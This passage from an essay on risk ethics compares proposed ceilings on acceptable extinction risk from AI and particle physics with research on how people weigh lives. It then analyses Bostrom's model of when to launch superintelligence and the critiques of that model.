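Physicists had a similar argument around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to run a new particle collider. Some people feared that it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched, and eventually the Earth, into more of the same. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this was impossible, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where similar collisions happen all the time. One group, at the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to argue that the chance of a fast catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, which they called a safe and stringent bound.

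Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive:

6,000,000,000 × 2/100,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

He argued that no government would have approved the collider if everyone knew it would kill exactly 120 people. He saw no reason to be more relaxed about a risk that might be equally bad in expectation, and thought most risk experts would agree. Alvaro de Rújula, the leader of the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

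De Rújula may have been thinking that 2 in 100 million was only a bound, as Kent stresses, and that the real risk was probably zero. That would be a good reason not to predict 120 deaths. But the multiplication is not absurd if someone offers the bound alone as proof of safety, because anyone who relies only on the bound must allow for the risk being that high. The Brookhaven group had shown how easily experts can misjudge what such a bound allows. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although for the population of the time it would allow up to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, they removed the reassurance and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

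Kent proposed a limit of his own, based on British rules for radioactive waste. As he reads them, the rules do not allow a risk above 1 in a million a year of an accident that would kill about five people. This comes to 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For the same expected toll, the chance of killing six billion people would have to be

0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000,000,000,000,

or one in a thousand trillion a year. Kent thought the limit should be well below even this, because people are averse to catastrophe. If one also counted everyone who might live over the next billion years, he calculated, it would have to be ten million times lower still.

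It is hard to see how anyone could show that an experiment met such a limit. The chance that physicists have made a mistake in their safety argument is surely greater than one in a thousand trillion, and more careful calculation can't remove it. Kent responds to the objection that his limits are Utopian and would stop progress by saying that people should not give up so easily. He adds that further research before the full experiment at Brookhaven could have lowered the bounds a great deal. He also accepts that a limit should perhaps allow for benefits, since a discovery in physics could one day save many lives. He thinks the worst arrangement is to let scientists with an interest in an experiment decide afterwards that whatever bound they have found is low enough.

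### Ceilings proposed for AI

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines make around 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in every 10 million flights. He suggests that figure as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

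Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from nuclear power instead. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a meltdown and concludes that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The table compares these proposals with Compton's and Kent's, using today's population of about eight billion.

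| Limit | Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Kent | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Compton, according to Horgan | 1 in 3 million | About 2,700 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 8 to 80 |
| Kent | 1 in a thousand trillion | 0.000008 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Compton was thinking of one explosion, while Kent's limit applies to each year, as Russell's presumably does. Price took his figure from single flights and does not give a period for AI. Over a century, a risk of one in 100 million a year would add up to about one in a million.

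Russell's ceiling is lenient by Kent's reasoning, even though it sounds extremely strict. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many. To keep the expected toll the same, the permitted chance would have to fall from one in 10 million to about one in 80 trillion. Russell lowers it only ten- to a hundredfold. He is probably relying on a rough sense that extinction must be held to a higher standard than any other accident, an approach that requires less agreement about how to value lives.

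Russell adds that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples imply a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Several heads of technology companies have stated probabilities of 10% or more, though not always for extinction. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, between one million and ten million times Russell's ceiling. The comparison does not depend on the most alarming estimates, because the risk would have to be many thousands of times lower than these executives believe to come close to any ceiling in the table except Compton's.

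People who insist on zero risk might well accept Russell's ceiling, since it is lower than the smallest chance in the wheat experiment and they would probably treat it as zero. Showing that an AI system is below that ceiling is harder. Airlines can point to tens of millions of flights a year, but a new technology has no such record, and estimates of its risk may depend heavily on who makes them. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch.

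In practice, Russell's ceiling would probably stop developers from building the most powerful systems until they had a far better way to prove them safe. Those who expect great benefits from AI will object that such a test is impossible to pass. Unlike a break-even risk calculation, none of these ceilings shows how large AI's benefits would have to be to justify a given chance of disaster.

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports a related demand from the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent AI. His own calculation gave 90%. Compton, however, had stated both his estimate of the risk and the limit he would not exceed. A company that published only its estimate would still have to say what it would do at 1%, and whether it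 would act differently at 10%.

### Limits on what a system can do

AI companies have tended to use a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. It specifies an ability, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon, that would make extra safeguards necessary if a model had it. Koessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds. The companies did not appear to have clear limits on how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could still define these by capability.

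Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving limits on a model's capabilities from limits on risk. Suppose that regulators allow a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack, and analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 100,000. Testers would try to find out how much scientific help would raise it by that amount, and the company would set its capability threshold at that level. If there were really 100 such groups, a model at the threshold would add about ten times the allowed risk.

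Because such guesses are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which testers can check more directly. They want risk estimates to inform decisions but not settle them. Their strongest argument for stating a risk limit is that a company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to find its risk acceptable, and a limit named in advance is harder to change. The company can still lower its estimate of the risk, and with so little data it may find an excuse to do so. They suggest that outside assessors could make this harder, especially if each one estimates only a single step towards the harm.

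A capability threshold also lets a company avoid saying how many deaths it would accept, though it still accepts some chance of deaths. A cynic might suspect the company of the concealment that Fiske and Tetlock expected from officials, but the difficulty of measuring risk explains capability thresholds equally well. The company's policy would look much the same in either case.

A risk limit for each company protects people less than the same limit for the whole industry. If ten developers each keep their yearly risk at Russell's one in 100 million, humanity faces a yearly risk of one in 10 million. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies measure only the risk they add to what others are doing, each could behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

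### Who may decide

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and relies on judgement instead. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the risk remaining after safety measures must be "judged to be acceptable". For the most powerful general-purpose models, measures must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. A decision about what is acceptable is easier to defend if the person making it does not profit from the outcome.

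Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies and organizations concerned with AI safety have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. Writing in 2025, mainly about military uses, they noted that governments had not yet agreed on which risks from AI to tolerate. They say companies use a supposed arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify adopting AI faster and relaxing the standards that apply to other dangerous equipment. They cite Starr, who thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that letting technical experts also decide what the public should bear was a mark of an autocratic society.

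Russell takes extinction far more seriously than Khlaaf and West do, but he also objects to companies deciding for everyone else what risk to accept. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports his warning that technology executives are gambling with humanity's future. Lowering the probability of disaster would not fully answer his objection, because the executives would still be risking everyone else's lives as well as their own.

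Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds and think regulators are the most legitimate people to set them. They note that American nuclear regulators consulted the public before settling their safety goals in 1983. A government that did the same for AI would have to ask its citizens what chance of extinction they would accept, and some would be offended by the question. The government would also be setting a limit for people in other countries without asking them.

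## Counting lives saved against lives lost

A government that asked its citizens to accept some chance of extinction would probably tell them how many lives AI could save. With lives on both sides, the choice becomes a tragic trade-off, which on Tetlock's theory should provoke less outrage than trading lives for money. The hospital experiment supports this only in part. Across both of Robert's decisions, and assuming groups of equal size, outrage averaged 3.93 in the taboo case and 3.77 in the tragic one. The difference is small because readers of the taboo case were lenient when Robert spent the money to save Johnny.

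The choice between two dying boys was also unusual because both were in similar positions. In most real decisions, some of the people are safe until somebody acts, are known only as a number in a forecast, or have not been born.

### Moving danger from one person to another

*Switching Away from Utilitarianism* describes a test of exchanging one life for another. A runaway trolley is heading for one person, and someone could switch it to another track, where it would kill a different person. Someone who only counts lives would have no reason to object, since one person dies either way. Only 22% of the people who read this story thought it acceptable to switch. Among other participants, who read about a painting on each track, 60% thought switching was acceptable. The experiment was small, with 100 people across the two versions, but the gap is wide.

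In the trolley problem, the person on the other track is in danger only if someone pulls the switch. Robert endangered neither boy, which may be why readers were fairly lenient about his choice. A policy that puts new people at risk to save others looks more like the trolley problem, and its supporters will have to show that it saves more lives than it takes. Even that may not be enough, since the simulated drug regulators delayed approving a drug that would kill some patients but save many more.

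### Victims nobody has picked yet

When a toddler named Jessica McClure was trapped in a well in Texas, the public sent her family over $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. But donors may have responded to how much they knew about Jessica, so Small and Loewenstein wanted to find out whether people give more when someone has already become the victim, even if they know nothing about that person.

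In one experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens and then drew cards, half of which took the money away. Those who kept their tokens could share them with one of the losers, whom they picked by drawing a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody ever learned whose number it was. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew afterwards gave $2.12. About the same proportion of each group gave nothing.

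In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh earned $5 for filling in a survey and then read a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four needy families. One version said the charity had already chosen one of them for a new house, and the other said it would choose one. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

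Later research gives little support to the wider claim that people give more to identified victims. Lee and Feeley combined 22 experiments in 2016, many of which used names or photographs, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier and colleagues later adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to almost zero. Donors clearly can give a lot of money to a single famous case, but television coverage and a child's story may explain that better than any general preference for identified people.

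If people do prefer to help identified victims, pointing this out may not help the statistical ones. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people about this preference before asking them to donate. Those people gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. Maier and colleagues tried to reproduce the main result of that research in a different form and failed, so this finding is uncertain too.

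### A large share or a large number

An identified victim can also be a larger share of the people in danger than a statistical one. *Sympathy and callousness* points out that a donor who rescues Jessica saves one child out of one, or 100% of those in danger. A donor who pays for vaccines may save ten children out of a million. Some of the apparent concern for identified people could therefore be a preference for solving a large share of a problem.

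In one experiment in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996), 54 students read stories about refugees from Rwanda and compared government programmes to help them. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Nearly all the students understood that both would save the same number, but 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, while 14% preferred the larger one and 42% had no preference.

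Another 162 students judged whether a small country should send a plane that could purify enough water to keep 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet 45% of the need in a small camp but only 2% in a large one. Students agreed to send it in 93% of the small-camp cases and 59% of the large-camp cases, excluding those who wrongly thought it would save more people in the small camp. When the researchers asked students in the first experiment to explain their answers, only one mentioned riots over scarce water and seven mentioned fresh infection, though a lower risk of either would be a sensible reason to prefer a small camp. Several of the seven who mentioned infection preferred the large camp.

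The students in a third experiment ran an imaginary charity with $10 million to give to a medical institution. They stated the smallest number of lives a treatment would have to save to deserve the money. About two-thirds asked for more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answers were:

| Deaths from the disease last year | Lives the treatment would have to save |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 |
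| 160,000 | 60,000 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 |

By these standards, a treatment that saved 50,000 people would not have earned the money for either of the two larger diseases. It would have for the smallest, but that disease had fewer than 50,000 victims. Students who gave the same answer for every disease required far fewer lives saved, with a median of 100. When the researchers then showed the students three treatments side by side, most ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by share. People seem able to compare numbers of lives well enough when they see them together.

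Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people. The plane result replicated both times. The programme result reversed in all three attempts, with people preferring to save the smaller share. The plane scenarios stated what percentage of the need each plane would meet, which may have encouraged people to judge by percentages. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* reports that people who would rather save 10 lives out of 10 than 11 out of 100 tend to deliberate less and do worse on a numeracy test. People therefore prefer to save larger shares in some settings but not in others.

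The way a death toll is divided up can also change how large it seems. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study in which a war's perceived size grew in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. A war that killed a thousand times as many people would therefore seem only about nine times as large (1,000^0.32 ≈ 9). When people saw the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in direct proportion to the numbers. An advocate who wants people to feel how large ordinary mortality is has good reason to quote it as deaths per day.

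Extinction is an odd case for this research because preventing it would save everyone, the largest share possible, but most actual measures would reduce its probability only slightly. A cut from 10% to 9.99% looks negligible, even though it would save an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive.

### Deaths from the virus and deaths from the response

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers study such trade-offs while governments were making them. Lockdowns prevented infections, but they also led to lost jobs and schooling and could harm people's health. *Willingness to Bear Economic Costs in the Fight Against the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that many people were disgusted by policies that gave up social distancing to protect the economy. It interprets Tetlock's model to mean that people should always put health before money, and should accept similar economic costs to fight Covid-19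 as to fight an occupational disease.

People did make trade-offs when researchers gave them concrete options. Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, asked a sample of Dutch adults to choose repeatedly between ways of relaxing the lockdown, described only by their effects, including deaths, lost income and harm to education. Researchers can work out an exchange rate from many such choices. For example, if people were equally likely to choose a policy with ten more deaths and one that leaves 300 more children behind at school, they would be treating one death as equal to 30 children falling behind. The participants' actual choices implied that the average citizen would accept lasting harm to some children's education to avoid one death, but only up to a limit.

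Those participants were choosing for themselves, and nobody asked how angry they would be at a minister who made the same choice. *Moralization of Covid-19 health response* (Graso, Chen and Reynolds, 2020) addressed that question more directly. In two studies, the researchers found, as they had expected, that people tolerated harmful side effects more readily when these came from fighting the virus than when they came from protecting the economy or pursuing some unrelated goal. They attributed the difference to weaker moral outrage at harm caused by fighting Covid-19. The difference was greater among liberals and among people who worried more about catching the virus.

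Political sympathies could reverse the reaction. Chen told the University of Illinois that people who identified as very conservative felt less outrage than liberals at arguments against Covid-19 restrictions. When a scientist challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open, conservatives were more outraged than liberals. Both sides may have cared about lives and disagreed about which policy would lead to more deaths. But the reversal suggests that outrage did not depend only on whether someone had weighed lives.

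Living through an emergency with mass deaths does not reliably make people more willing to sacrifice some people to save more. *Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared older adults' answers to moral dilemmas in 2014 and 2020. In 2020 they were less willing to violate someone's rights for the greater good, giving about 0.7 fewer such responses out of a possible eight. Other changes over those six years could have contributed, and Francis and McNabb found the opposite in an online study.

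### A hundred million lives from a tiny probability

In all these studies the lives belonged to people who were alive already. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counted people who might live in the future. He was writing about existential risks, which threaten to bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, and each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

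10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Bostrom then considered reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying gives

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

which is a hundred million lives, or a hundred times a million. If one counts only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction saves 80 expected lives. More than 99.9999% of the value therefore comes from people who do not exist yet and may never exist.

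The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they already exist. Bostrom acknowledges that he is using a simplified version of one family of moral theories. He supports it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history.

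Bostrom went on to estimate that if future minds run on computers, there could be 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and says that even then, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply out to 10³⁰, ten billion times as many. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, but it suggests how little intuition helps anyone check a calculation on this scale.

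The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of this reasoning, turned it into a choice between two buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution. The other reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Torres argues that Bostrom's altruist would obviously have to press the second button and let the billion die, and regards this as a reason to reject the view. Formally, the choice sets lives against lives. But Torres's readers can picture the billion people dying, while the second button offers only a tiny change in a probability, so pressing it looks more like callousness than tragedy.

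The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls that in a 2016 book he was "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy. An official who did so could decide to kill 99 million people for a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in extinction risk. The deaths would be certain, but nobody could ever measure whether the risk had fallen. Häggström takes the danger of extinction very seriously, so he was not objecting to the goal of preventing it.

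Bostrom's paper contains a partial defence. He offers reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and says it is not absolutely valid because there are other moral ends. Comparing the value of two outcomes also does not settle what anyone may do to bring one about. A charity can think that preventing pandemics does more good than curing blindness without thinking it is allowed to blind people to prevent a pandemic.

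The paper also suggests an answer to Torres's buttons. Bostrom thinks that saving a billion people would almost certainly change existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. The sudden death of a billion people could easily lead to war or the collapse of governments, so someone who cared only about existential risk might well press the first button. Torres can stipulate that the deaths would have no such effects. Many people would also find it strange if the reason for saving a billion people were what their deaths might do to everyone else.

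The number itself is also open to doubt. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are inflated. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives, for instance, assumes that if humanity avoids the catastrophe in question, it will survive for the rest of the billion years. Bostrom mentions estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk in this century. If the risk stayed at 10% every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, which at a billion people per century makes 10¹⁰ lives. The same tiny reduction in this century's risk would then be worth

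10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 100 lives

and not a hundred million. Someone who expects the danger to pass after a few centuries can keep most of Bostrom's figure. But that is a forecast about the very distant future, and the whole argument depends on it.

### Lives on both sides of the AI debate

People can reach alarming conclusions about AI without counting unborn people. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if companies build it soon, called for an international ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and to accept some risk of nuclear war if enforcing the ban required it. He did not propose that anyone use nuclear weapons first, but he openly weighed one possible catastrophe against another.

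The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the opposite argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October. He expected AI to prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes and pandemics, and concluded that slowing it down would cause deaths. He called preventable deaths "a form of murder" when the AI that could have prevented them was kept from existing.

Both men's arguments fit the same calculation. Suppose that enforcing Yudkowsky's ban raised the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people by one percentage point. This would cost ten million expected lives, and the ban would make up for it if it lowered the chance of extinction by

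10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.125%.

If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a year's delay would need to cut the chance of extinction by only a tenth as much, or 0.0125 percentage points, to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is so likely that a delay could easily meet either condition. Andreessen dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone, so in his view a delay has only downsides. They disagree mainly about what AI will do, and very little about whether lives count.

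Their readers will probably consider more than the totals. An airstrike would kill people who were in no danger before it, like the person on the other track, and those people could object that they had threatened nobody. The patients in Andreessen's argument would die of diseases they already had, and nobody could say which of them AI would have cured. Given omission bias, "murder" is a very strong word for delay. By using it, Andreessen asks readers to feel the outrage they normally keep for killers toward people who want to be careful. Yudkowsky, by contrast, asks them to see an attack that would normally outrage them as a way to protect everyone.

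In 2013 Bostrom counted future people and concluded that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. In 2026 he counted only people already alive, 170,000 of whom die every day, and mostly favoured building superintelligent AI quickly. Häggström had been uneasy about the earlier calculation. He found such a policy abhorrent and said that the thought of policymakers reading the new paper gave him nightmares. He objects that the paper leaves out future generations and never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

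## Calculating how much extinction risk from AI is worth taking

The calculation that alarmed Häggström compares two life expectancies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or who will exist regardless of what anyone chooses. On this view, extinction is a disaster because it would kill the eight billion people now alive, not because it would prevent future generations from being born.

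### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that superintelligence would let doctors stop people from ageing, so that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

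Let *x* be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. At exactly 97%, life expectancy after launch is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, still slightly more than 40. But 42 years describes neither outcome, since in one everybody dies immediately and in the other people live for centuries.

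Bostrom also gives a general condition. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the yearly chance of dying stays at *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. People can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with one. Launching gives them more if

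*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The table shows the highest risk that meets this condition in several cases.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life unchanged | Quality of life doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0% | 50% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 140 years | 71% | 86% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom considers a gain of only 20 years of life in case superintelligence fails to stop ageing, and this lowers the limit to 33%. That is still far higher than the ceilings Russell, Price and Kent proposed, because his limit depends almost entirely on the benefits.

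The model also assumes that everyone would share the gains, which some readers of the paper doubted. If only one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The limit would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Russell and others have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison, and his formula helps to explain why. A roulette player who survives has the same life as before, so *m* and *q* do not change and the highest acceptable risk is zero.

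He instead proposes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small chance of dying each day. The operation may kill him immediately, but if it succeeds he gains years of better health. A patient with six months left who could expect 17.5 years after a successful operation would have the same 1-to-35 ratio as in Bostrom's simple model, and so the same 97% limit. Many people in that position would accept a very dangerous operation.

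In Bostrom's analogy, the untreated disease stands for ordinary mortality, which amounts to 170,000 deaths a day. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The analogy also turns what could look like a taboo trade-off, everyone's lives against a company's profit, into a tragic one with lives on both sides. This is an interpretation that nobody seems to have tested on AI. The description is only as honest as the forecast behind it, and a company that built superintelligence mainly to sell advertising could still cite the 170,000.

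Unlike humanity, the patient risks only his own life. He also has only months left, whereas the average person alive today has decades in which a safer operation might become available.

### How long to wait

Bostrom takes up that last difference by letting the risk fall over time. Waiting gives safety researchers another year, but some people die during it who might have lived to benefit. It is worth waiting as long as the first effect outweighs the second. If *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, the best delay in years is

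*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is optimal in the model. The table gives results for an initial risk of 50%. The last two columns add a discount rate of 3%, so people value a year of life 3% less for each year they must wait for it.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay, with discounting | Risk at launch, with discounting |
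|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 20 months | 1% | 20 months | 1% |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and researchers soon finish most of the work when it is fast. Discounting makes people wait longer because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries they hope to gain but barely reduces the value of the years they could lose soon. The effect weakens if life after launch would be better as well as longer. With discounting and risk falling by 5% a year, making life twice as good cuts the best delay from 15 years to six. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the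 better life sooner.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million of the eight billion now alive. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than a third of that, about 0.8% a year. Most people die old, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses far fewer people in the first few years than the model assumes.

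This can change the recommendation. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by 5% a year, so that waiting one year lowers it by one percentage point. At the model's death rate, an average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which lowers her chance of reaching the long life by 2.5% × 80% = 2 points. The formula therefore recommends launching at once. At the actual death rate, she loses only about 0.6 points, so waiting at least a year would be better. The advantage of waiting would shrink as today's population aged.

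The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. If the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice under his formula is an immediate launch for someone with ten years left and a delay of about 15 years for someone with 60. He adds that a policy of giving priority to the worst off would probably favour an earlier launch. One way of calculating that priority gives older people more weight because they have less time left, the reverse of the EPA's senior discount.

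In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build the technology from a pause between building and deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about a year. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

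He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four such tests out of five. Even these weak tests help, provided the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails. Bostrom warns that during a pause, governments might exempt military projects or work might continue in secret, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause while still ahead, but notes that any lead is only a few months.

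### The 95% launch and the coin flip

Häggström writes that Bostrom's paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a 95% risk of doom. By the formula for the basic timing model, this is true only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, which is almost no progress. Bostrom describes some of the values in his tables as perhaps unrealistically extreme. At 1% a year, the optimal wait is 31 years, but the risk at launch would still be 69%. Häggström would hardly find that risk reassuring, so his objection does not depend on the 95% figure.

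He thinks ordinary people would reject the whole exercise. He guesses that if someone asked them what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they would say something like "what the f**k have you been smoking?" rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. He reports no survey, but his guess fits Tetlock's account of how people react to such comparisons. Their answers might soften if someone pressed them with much smaller risks, as happened in the wheat experiment.

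Bostrom accepts that most people dislike gambling with their lives. He says few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. To allow for this, he assumes that each additional year is worth less the more years a person already has. His main version takes a curve from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan grows with its length raised to the power 0.74. Without discounting, this lowers the simple model's limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%.

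The curve may not be cautious enough. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip, but she would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double her remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that as well. The same kind of curve can describe more cautious people:

| Highest risk of death a person would accept to double her remaining years | Highest risk she would accept for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
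|---|---|
| 40% (Bostrom's main version) | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

A person in the bottom row is as consistent as one in the top row, but values the years she already expects much more than any she might add. Using the model as a guide to what people would accept therefore requires knowing how they feel about gambles on this scale. The studies of lifespan preferences that Bostrom draws on did not ask about human extinction.

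According to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction from continued AI development, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls the highest such risk a person would accept their Faust parameter. Häggström declines to give his own number but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

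### Risking lives for wealth

Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk come mostly from the longer lives AI could bring. The economist Charles Jones has examined the case where AI mainly makes people richer. In his 2024 paper, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner who wants to maximize total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

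In Jones's model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Bostrom's general condition can illustrate this if we leave life expectancy unchanged. If wealth from AI made each year of life 20% better, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. If people were already comfortable and the same wealth made each year only 2% better, it would be about 2%.

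Jones had made a related argument about safety in earlier work. As people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them but an extra year of life keeps its value, so a rich society may reasonably give up some growth to prevent deaths. Even someone willing to compare lives with money therefore has an economic reason to be cautious about AI.

When Jones lets AI reduce mortality as well, the planner tolerates much more risk in total. In the illustration above, doubling life expectancy would raise the 17% limit to 58%. The gamble then means risking lives to save lives, rather than for money. That change makes it more worthwhile to economists and may also make it less offensive to people, although Jones's models don't measure offence.

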